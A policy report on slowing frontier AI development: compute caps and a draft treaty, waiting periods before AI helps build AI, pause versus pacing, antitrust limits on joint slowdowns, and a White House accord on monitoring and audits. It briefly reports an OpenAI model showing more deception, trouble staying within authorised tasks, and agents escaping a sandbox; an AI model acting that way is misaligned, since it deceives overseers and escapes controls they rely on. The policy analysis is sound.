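A cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations means little until it is converted into chips and days. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then

days = cap ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| Operations | Chip-days | Example of a run that reaches the total | Where the number appears |
|---|---|---|---|
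| 10²² | 290 | 16 chips for 18 days | MIRI draft: training needs approval above this |
| 10²³ | 2,900 | 100 chips for 29 days | MIRI draft: ban on further training of older models above this |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days | MIRI draft: ban on new training runs above this |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 10,000 chips for 29 days | SB 27: definition of a frontier model |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 30,000 chips for 96 days | California's transparency law |

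The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of an H100, an Nvidia chip that the MIRI draft uses as its unit of computing power. That maximum is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips work faster with less precise numbers. Assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% of the maximum speed, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days instead of 18. An agreement therefore has to state how to count operations. Their draft uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations, so that a developer can't lower its total by changing the number format.

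A lower cap is harder to enforce because smaller groups of chips can break it. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 30,000 chips in the last row would cost over $900 million, while the 1,000 chips needed to reach 10²⁴ in a month would cost about $31 million. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A cap of 10²⁶ would therefore affect a handful of very visible companies, while a cap of 10²⁴ would require governments to know where far more of the world's AI chips are.

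### How a fixed cap loosens

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a cap of C allows models as capable as those that would have needed C × gᵗ at the start.

Scher and colleagues set g at 3, using a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. That figure may now be too low, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled in a year. If algorithmic progress alone had doubled in speed, each year would bring what previously took two, and g would be 9 (3 × 3). This is only an illustration, because METR was measuring overall improvement at one company.

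| Years after a 10²⁴ cap takes effect | What the cap then allows, g = 3 | What the cap then allows, g = 9 | Chips that can do the work of the original 1,000, g = 3 | The same, g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 333 | 111 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 111 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 37 | 1 or 2 |

After just over four years at the slower rate, a cap of 10²⁴ would permit models that would have needed 10²⁶ at the start. To keep capabilities constant, the parties would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own.

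SB 27's compute threshold could undermine its waiting period, which applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues think a new model just below that line could already be better than the older, larger models that a company would be allowed to use during a wait of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the line. But if the older model had used 10²⁶ operations and was six months old, algorithms would have to improve tenfold in half a year, far faster than Ho and colleagues estimate. This disagreement is a good reason to write a review date into any compute threshold.

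A fixed cap can still slow progress considerably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four to five times a year. Multiplying this by threefold annual algorithmic progress gives the growth in effective compute, which is 12 to 15 times a year. If a cap froze training compute at its current level, effective compute would still triple every year, which on a logarithmic scale is a little over two fifths of the previous rate. A cap at the frontier therefore slows progress without stopping it, unless the parties also restrict research.

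### A waiting period before AI helps build AI

To prevent full recursive self-improvement, Amodei proposes that a "frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" should not help improve later frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

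If each new model were used mainly to build the next one, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. The wait makes little difference while people do much of the research and new generations take months anyway. It would matter much more if AI could otherwise produce a new generation every few weeks. A cap on research compute has a more immediate effect, which is why Lifland and colleagues think the two limits work well together.

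Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days and applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The company may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 and 60 days to commercial pressure. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

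A law would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", and the passage gives no measure. There are several candidates:

- **Training compute.** A model could count as much stronger if it used, say, three times as much compute as the last one. Regulators could check this easily, but a company could avoid the wait by improving its algorithms instead.
- **Test scores.** A set gain on an agreed group of tests would be closer to what matters. But companies can train for particular tests, and scores stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly.
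- **Perplexity.** This measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI for a new yardstick of this kind. Small gains remain visible even when ordinary tests are too easy, but they don't show which dangerous abilities a model has acquired.
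- **Research speed.** Evaluators could give research tasks to the old and new models and compare how much each gets done. This is closest to the purpose of the wait, but the tests are expensive and depend on the company's internal data.

Research speed is the best measure in principle, with compute or perplexity as an easier first check. Whichever measure a law uses, the law also needs a fixed point of comparison. If a 10% gain triggered the wait and each model was compared only with the one before, a company could make five 9% improvements in a row and end up with a model 54% better without ever waiting. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

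SB 27 avoids the problem because its wait doesn't depend on how much stronger a model is. The wait applies to every model above the compute threshold and starts again whenever the developer changes the model's parameters. This is harder to evade, but even a trivial update would restart the wait. The bill also lets the developer sell access to the model during the wait. Lifland and colleagues point out that start-ups could then use it for AI research, and the results might reach the original developer.

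Häggström assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a point of no return, and that nothing advances during the waits. On these assumptions, waiting 14 days per generation would gain 84 days, and waiting 60 days would gain almost a year. But companies would keep doing research with their older models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for this using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one.

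Both results fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will provide. In Gould and Bostock's calculation, each day of the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. At that ratio, delaying it by a year would require a wait of nearly six months. The figures depend heavily on a speculative model of how AI research speeds up. The effect is small because the company loses only the difference between its newest model and its second newest. An agreement that aimed to gain a year would probably need a longer wait, a cap on research compute, or limits on older models too.

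### The most demanding design: MIRI's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) offered a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft of November 2025 is much more detailed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft is severe because the institute believes catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's treaty would stop progress toward superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

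The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, where decisions require consensus. A technical body would run the system from day to day. The main rules work as follows:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with advance reporting, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and methods from an approved list |
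| New training runs below 10²² | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Must be in declared, monitored facilities |
| Chip register | Due within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then updated at least every 90 days |
| Transfers of AI chips | At least 14 days' notice, and approval before the transfer |

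The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, and companies could keep running their existing models. But the ban on new training would be stricter than a freeze at the current scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Many have public weights that nobody can recall, so the draft also limits how much further they can be trained.

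Caps below the existing maximum have precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its parties to scrap dozens of large warships, and START required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that states can adopt such rules, not that the rules would work for AI.

The 16-chip limit is a compromise. Few private individuals own that many chips, and at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But the limit would not stay safe for long if algorithms kept improving. At the slower rate in the table above, in less than four years 16 chips could do the work that originally took 1,000.

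The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. The research limits cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments would have to monitor, and prohibited work, which they could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal unless it made AI more capable in general.

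These restrictions are the most intrusive part of the draft, but without them the compute cap would fail. They have some precedent in the American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated certain information as restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The courts have not settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. Restricted AI research would also be harder to separate from harmless work than nuclear secrets are, since a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one.

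Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They judge these drawbacks smaller than the risks of racing, and accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. If a state persisted in forbidden work, the draft treaty would permit other parties to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

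Part of the draft treaty is already out of date. It concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people used them. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development. A 2027 version of the treaty would probably need to limit the use of existing models for AI research, and inspectors would find those limits harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs.

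### Cap, pause or pacing

These options overlap. A compute cap at the frontier slows progress, and the same cap combined with research limits comes close to a pause. A very long waiting period would also be close to a pause on AI-led research. The options differ mainly in how much time they are meant to gain and how many parties must take part.

Supporters of a cap value its clarity. A company can know before it starts whether a training run is legal, and a government can count chips without needing a theory of intelligence. But the number is a guess, because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. The cap may be too high to prevent the danger, or so low that it blocks useful models for no benefit. The right number also changes every year. A cap works best where the parties can lower it quickly and where it is only one of several limits.

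The same uncertainty underlies the case for a pause. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers can't predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, they should stop well before that point, while controlling training is still enough. Stopping later would also let chips spread further and give states more time to build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some researchers hope that AI itself will do most of the alignment work and that a short pause would therefore be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy enough to work on it.

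Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and delay great benefits, and he believes developers can make AI safe. His objection about authoritarian states is strongest against a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere reached the same level, unless other states joined or the two powers restrained them. The objection is weaker against a verified pause that includes China, because no authoritarian rival would then be moving ahead with a large project. The argument about benefits applies to any long pause, and its weight depends on how likely a disaster is.

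Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This limits what the United States risks by going first, but it relies on officials noticing in time that the negotiations have failed, and on companies being able to restart quickly after months of lost work.

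Pacing requires much less. Companies can begin without a treaty, people keep most of the benefits of new models, and the parties can tighten the limits as they learn. But even small delays hurt the companies that make them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The short American lead over China also limits how much time pacing within the United States can gain.

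Critics doubt this is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. Häggström compares pacing to driving a little more slowly through fog near a cliff, and thinks a company that believes its work could destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the premise that care and competence can make the risk small, and says Amodei asserts it without argument. Other sceptics distrust the motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that an earlier appeal for a pause came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that some see such warnings as business strategy.

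The choice depends mostly on how long safety research needs. If a few extra months would let developers fix known problems, pacing can provide that time with tolerable drawbacks. If the work needs a decade, every waiting period now under discussion is too short, and only an international halt with limits on research would last long enough. Nobody yet knows which is true. An agreement that starts with pacing could therefore specify in advance what evidence would trigger stricter limits, such as a model that deceives its evaluators or a measured jump in the speed of AI research. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he has not said what would convince it.

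## Making agreements among companies under competition law

Under US competition law, a company runs little risk if it decides by itself to slow down AI development, but if it agrees with its rivals to do so, it may owe its customers three times their losses. The legal risk is therefore greatest for a joint slowdown, which is the step that matters most for pacing.

### What companies do alone

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped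 from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. They received it to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

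Both companies gave up some sales without any promise from their rivals. But the delays lasted weeks or months, Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally, and each company was applying its own standards, which it could change.

Some companies make their precautions depend on what others do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in its October 2024 version, which the company has since replaced. One company's precautions achieve less once a rival has created the same danger, but if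 every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

The condition can also favor caution. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with both kinds of clause would copy its rivals, and in Fernández Domingos and Han's model, such copying could make either care or recklessness persist.

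OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a last-minute race, but it would decide which rivals qualified. It could make the promise without a competitor's agreement but would need one to carry it out, and it left the details to be agreed case by case.

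### What companies already share

Much of the industry's routine cooperation goes through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts by outsiders to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. For example, a company that discovers a way to make models ignore their safety training can warn the others before criminals use it on their models. The Forum also publishes guidance on testing models. It does not limit how fast its members develop AI, and it cannot order any of them to hold back a model.

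In mid-September 2026, OpenAI said it was developing safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the work had been going on for several weeks.

### Amodei's three-step plan

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps for pacing the frontier:

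1. Each frontier AI company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so far as each side can verify compliance.

The steps can overlap or happen in a different order. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step are legally difficult. He wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

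The heads of rival companies responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed early that afternoon on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening but said the details still needed work. Parekh also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter. None of these statements included a number, a date or a definition of slowing down.

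Critics call the plan self-serving. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it wanted the government to require every company to do the testing that Anthropic already did. Karpf would rather have regulators enforce existing law and hold companies liable for harm. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal would look like a bid for regulatory capture.

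Whether a common limit on the pace of AI development favours the leading companies depends on its design. Expensive licences would hurt small challengers most, while a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would hurt the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. Anthropic has imposed a short waiting period of this kind on itself, so the charge of self-interest is stronger against some parts of its programme than others. That charge is also a good reason not to let the companies write the terms of a joint slowdown by themselves.

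### When the law finds an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only if two or more companies have agreed, but they need not sign anything. In a 1984 case, the Supreme Court described the test as whether the companies had a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and a court can infer that commitment from what they say and do.

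Companies may lawfully watch each other and make the same choice. If Google delays a model because it has seen OpenAI delay one, the two have not agreed on anything. Courts look for further evidence of an agreement, such as meetings, an invitation followed by acceptance, or conduct that would make no business sense unless the others joined in. This last kind of evidence is awkward for advocates of pacing, who argue publicly that a company gains little by slowing down alone. If several companies then slow down at once, a plaintiff can use that argument as evidence that they had an understanding.

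Public statements can serve as evidence too. In 2016 a federal judge allowed passengers to pursue a claim that four large airlines had coordinated to limit the number of seats they offered, partly through public remarks about "capacity discipline".

The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. But they may not restrain trade among themselves to pressure the government. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. AI companies can therefore campaign together for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, but jointly stopping work until Congress passes one would be much riskier.

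### Which agreements are illegal in themselves

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then show that the agreement benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

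| What companies do | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | No agreement, so section 1 does not apply | Private assurances that rivals will do the same |
| Several companies ask for a law | Lawful lobbying | Slowing down together to put pressure on the government |
| A shared test for dangerous capabilities | Rule of reason | Using the test to keep a rival out of the market |
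| Sharing details of attacks and safety flaws | Rule of reason, usually low risk | Adding prices, release dates or training plans |
| Separate contracts with one auditor who can trigger pauses | Uncertain | One company's failed test stops the others' work |
| A joint pause or speed limit | Possibly illegal per se | Fixed dates, mutual checks and penalties |

Safety standards are usually lawful because they help customers compare products and save companies from each developing the same test. But companies can also use safety as a pretext for standards that exclude a competitor. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit, citing safety. An AI standards body would be less open to such abuse if smaller developers and outside experts could vote, and if it published its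 reasons.

The risk of sharing information under competition law depends on what companies share. Details of a new cyberattack help the recipients protect their customers and reveal little about how the companies compete. A rival's training schedule would help a company decide how long it could delay without falling behind, yet monitoring an agreed slowdown requires this kind of information. An independent body could collect the schedules in confidence and tell the companies only whether everyone had complied. Companies would then share fewer secrets with each other, but the legal status of the slowdown would not change.

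A joint slowdown closely resembles an output restriction. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements. Unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement, a pause in AI would aim to protect the public, but it would also be a promise among rivals to develop a technology more slowly.

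The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer stop certain work and notify other developers when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The others then pause work on similar models while researchers study the danger, and everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure. A contract among the companies could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but the companies would still be limiting one another's output. Commitment, notification, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

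Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would have a better chance if they argued that a shared test produces models that customers value more, instead of arguing that competition is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the market. A company could not know in advance whether a court would agree.

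Legal risk can change the incentives in a race. In the two-company example at R = 40, each company gets 66.5 if both are careful and 59.6 if it goes fast against a careful rival. Suppose being careful together requires an agreement that exposes each company to an expected legal cost of L. Once L exceeds 6.9, each does better by breaking the agreement, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer joint care to a race until L reached 21.

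### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege one violation of section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

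The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites an employees' letter from July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and alleges that company representatives have met regularly since then. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

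The plaintiffs argue that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless he knew the plan might be illegal. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and Lehane confirmed the joint work the next day. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies went ahead knowing the risk. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for rules or an exemption.

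The plaintiffs' theory of harm is that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court decides that a slowdown made the service worth 5% less. The loss would be $120 million a year, or $360 million once damages are tripled. Under federal law, plaintiffs can generally collect the whole sum from any one defendant. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a company's lawyers may advise against an agreement they think they could probably defend.

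The case has two weaknesses. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and executives who praise an essay may not have committed their companies to anything. The plaintiffs also concede that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale, which makes it harder to show that subscribers have lost money. Evidence of detailed private talks about release dates or training runs would greatly strengthen the claim.

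By 3 October all four companies had received the complaint but none had answered it, and the court had not approved the subscribers as a class. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. Even a dismissal might not settle whether a real agreement to slow down would be legal, because a judge could find that the companies never made one.

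### Routes to legal cover

| Route | Who must act | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Show how the agencies would judge common kinds of cooperation | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Review letter or advisory opinion | One of the two agencies | States its view of a particular plan | The same, and the agency can change its mind |
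| Statutory waiver | Congress | Can block federal, state and private antitrust suits | Conduct outside the wording |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president or a delegated official, with the attorney general | A defence to antitrust suits over conduct within the agreement | Needs a link to national defence |
| Direct regulation | Congress | Companies obey a law and need no agreement | Slow, and hard to pass |

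In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, consulted a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom preferred guidance to an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarises their answers. Several thought courts could already separate genuine safety work from collusion but wanted prompt official answers about specific plans. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the 1978 engineering case, objected to letting agencies trade competition against safety at all. This expert also preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. The panel was small and chosen by the Chamber, which describes its members as coming from across the political spectrum.

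The agencies are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). An article in Lawfare suggests that new guidelines could place good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The agencies can move quickly, and during the pandemic in 2020 they aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days. But neither guidelines nor a letter would have stopped the subscribers, who are private plaintiffs, from suing.

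The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly fills this gap. Under the Act, courts judge joint research ventures and standards bodies by the rule of reason, and those that register are liable for only actual damages instead of triple damages. This would suit a joint safety laboratory or a shared set of tests, but not a pause, because the Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' separate research. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

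Congress could remove the risk of private suits with an exemption, similar to the one it gave in 2015 to companies that share information about cyber threats. A bill introduced by Senators Banks and Schiff in July 2026 would exempt AI companies that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). An exemption that narrow would protect work like the Frontier Model Forum's but not a coordinated slowdown. The companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a slowdown, according to Law360, and the Trump administration has called the effort "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and exemptions together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).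 Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

The Defense Production Act could allow an agreement among companies without new legislation from Congress. The president, or an official acting for the president, must first find that conditions may threaten national defence or preparations for it. Companies can then negotiate a voluntary agreement at meetings that officials supervise and record. The attorney general must find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defence against antitrust lawsuits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. An agreement to pace AI development would fit the act less naturally, because it would restrict production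 instead of increasing it. The government could argue that uncontrolled AI agents threaten critical infrastructure, but the present administration would have to want the agreement.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that directly requires developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, but considers such a law unlikely in the near term. Companies that obey it would not be conspiring, and it would also bind developers that had refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 take this approach. Until such a law passes, companies can share safety information and tests under existing rules, and can ask for a review letter before going further. A binding speed limit is risky without a statute or an agreement under the Defense Production Act.

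### European law

Companies that sell models in the European Union must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies had also cooperated lawfully on the technology, and the Commission objected only to the part of their cooperation that held back improvement.

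European law has a written exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only necessary restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. A shared safety test could meet these conditions. A general slowdown would have more trouble, since the companies would have to prove that holding back new models promotes progress and benefits consumers. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines the tension between competition law and cooperation on AI safety, and argues that companies can reduce it through careful design. An American waiver would not bind the European Commission, so a slowdown that covered models sold in Europe would also need legal protection there.

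## Moving from company pledges to enforceable law

A statute would avoid most of the antitrust risk, but Congress has not passed one, and most limits on American frontier developers are still promises. Some promises are worth much more than others, and five questions help to tell them apart:

1. **Is the duty specific?** Two honest readers should agree on whether the company has done what it promised.
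2. **Is it dated?** Without a deadline, a company that has done nothing can say it is still working on it.
3. **Can anyone check it?** Someone outside the company must be able to find out what happened.
4. **Is it public?** People need to see the result as well as the promise.
5. **Does a breach have a consequence?** The company should lose more by breaking the promise than it gains.

The pledge "We will invest in safety" fails all five questions. A company could instead promise that from 1 March an outside evaluator will test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before staff use it internally, and that the company will publish the results within 30 days. That promise passes the first four questions, and a contract or law could supply the fifth. Passing the first four may be enough in an assurance game, but the fifth is also needed in a prisoner's dilemma. The questions test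 only whether a promise will hold, and a precise, public and enforceable promise can still be useless.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not parties. The document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including the signatures, and calls for four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces their wording. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force added dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

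| Layer | What each company undertakes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
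| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

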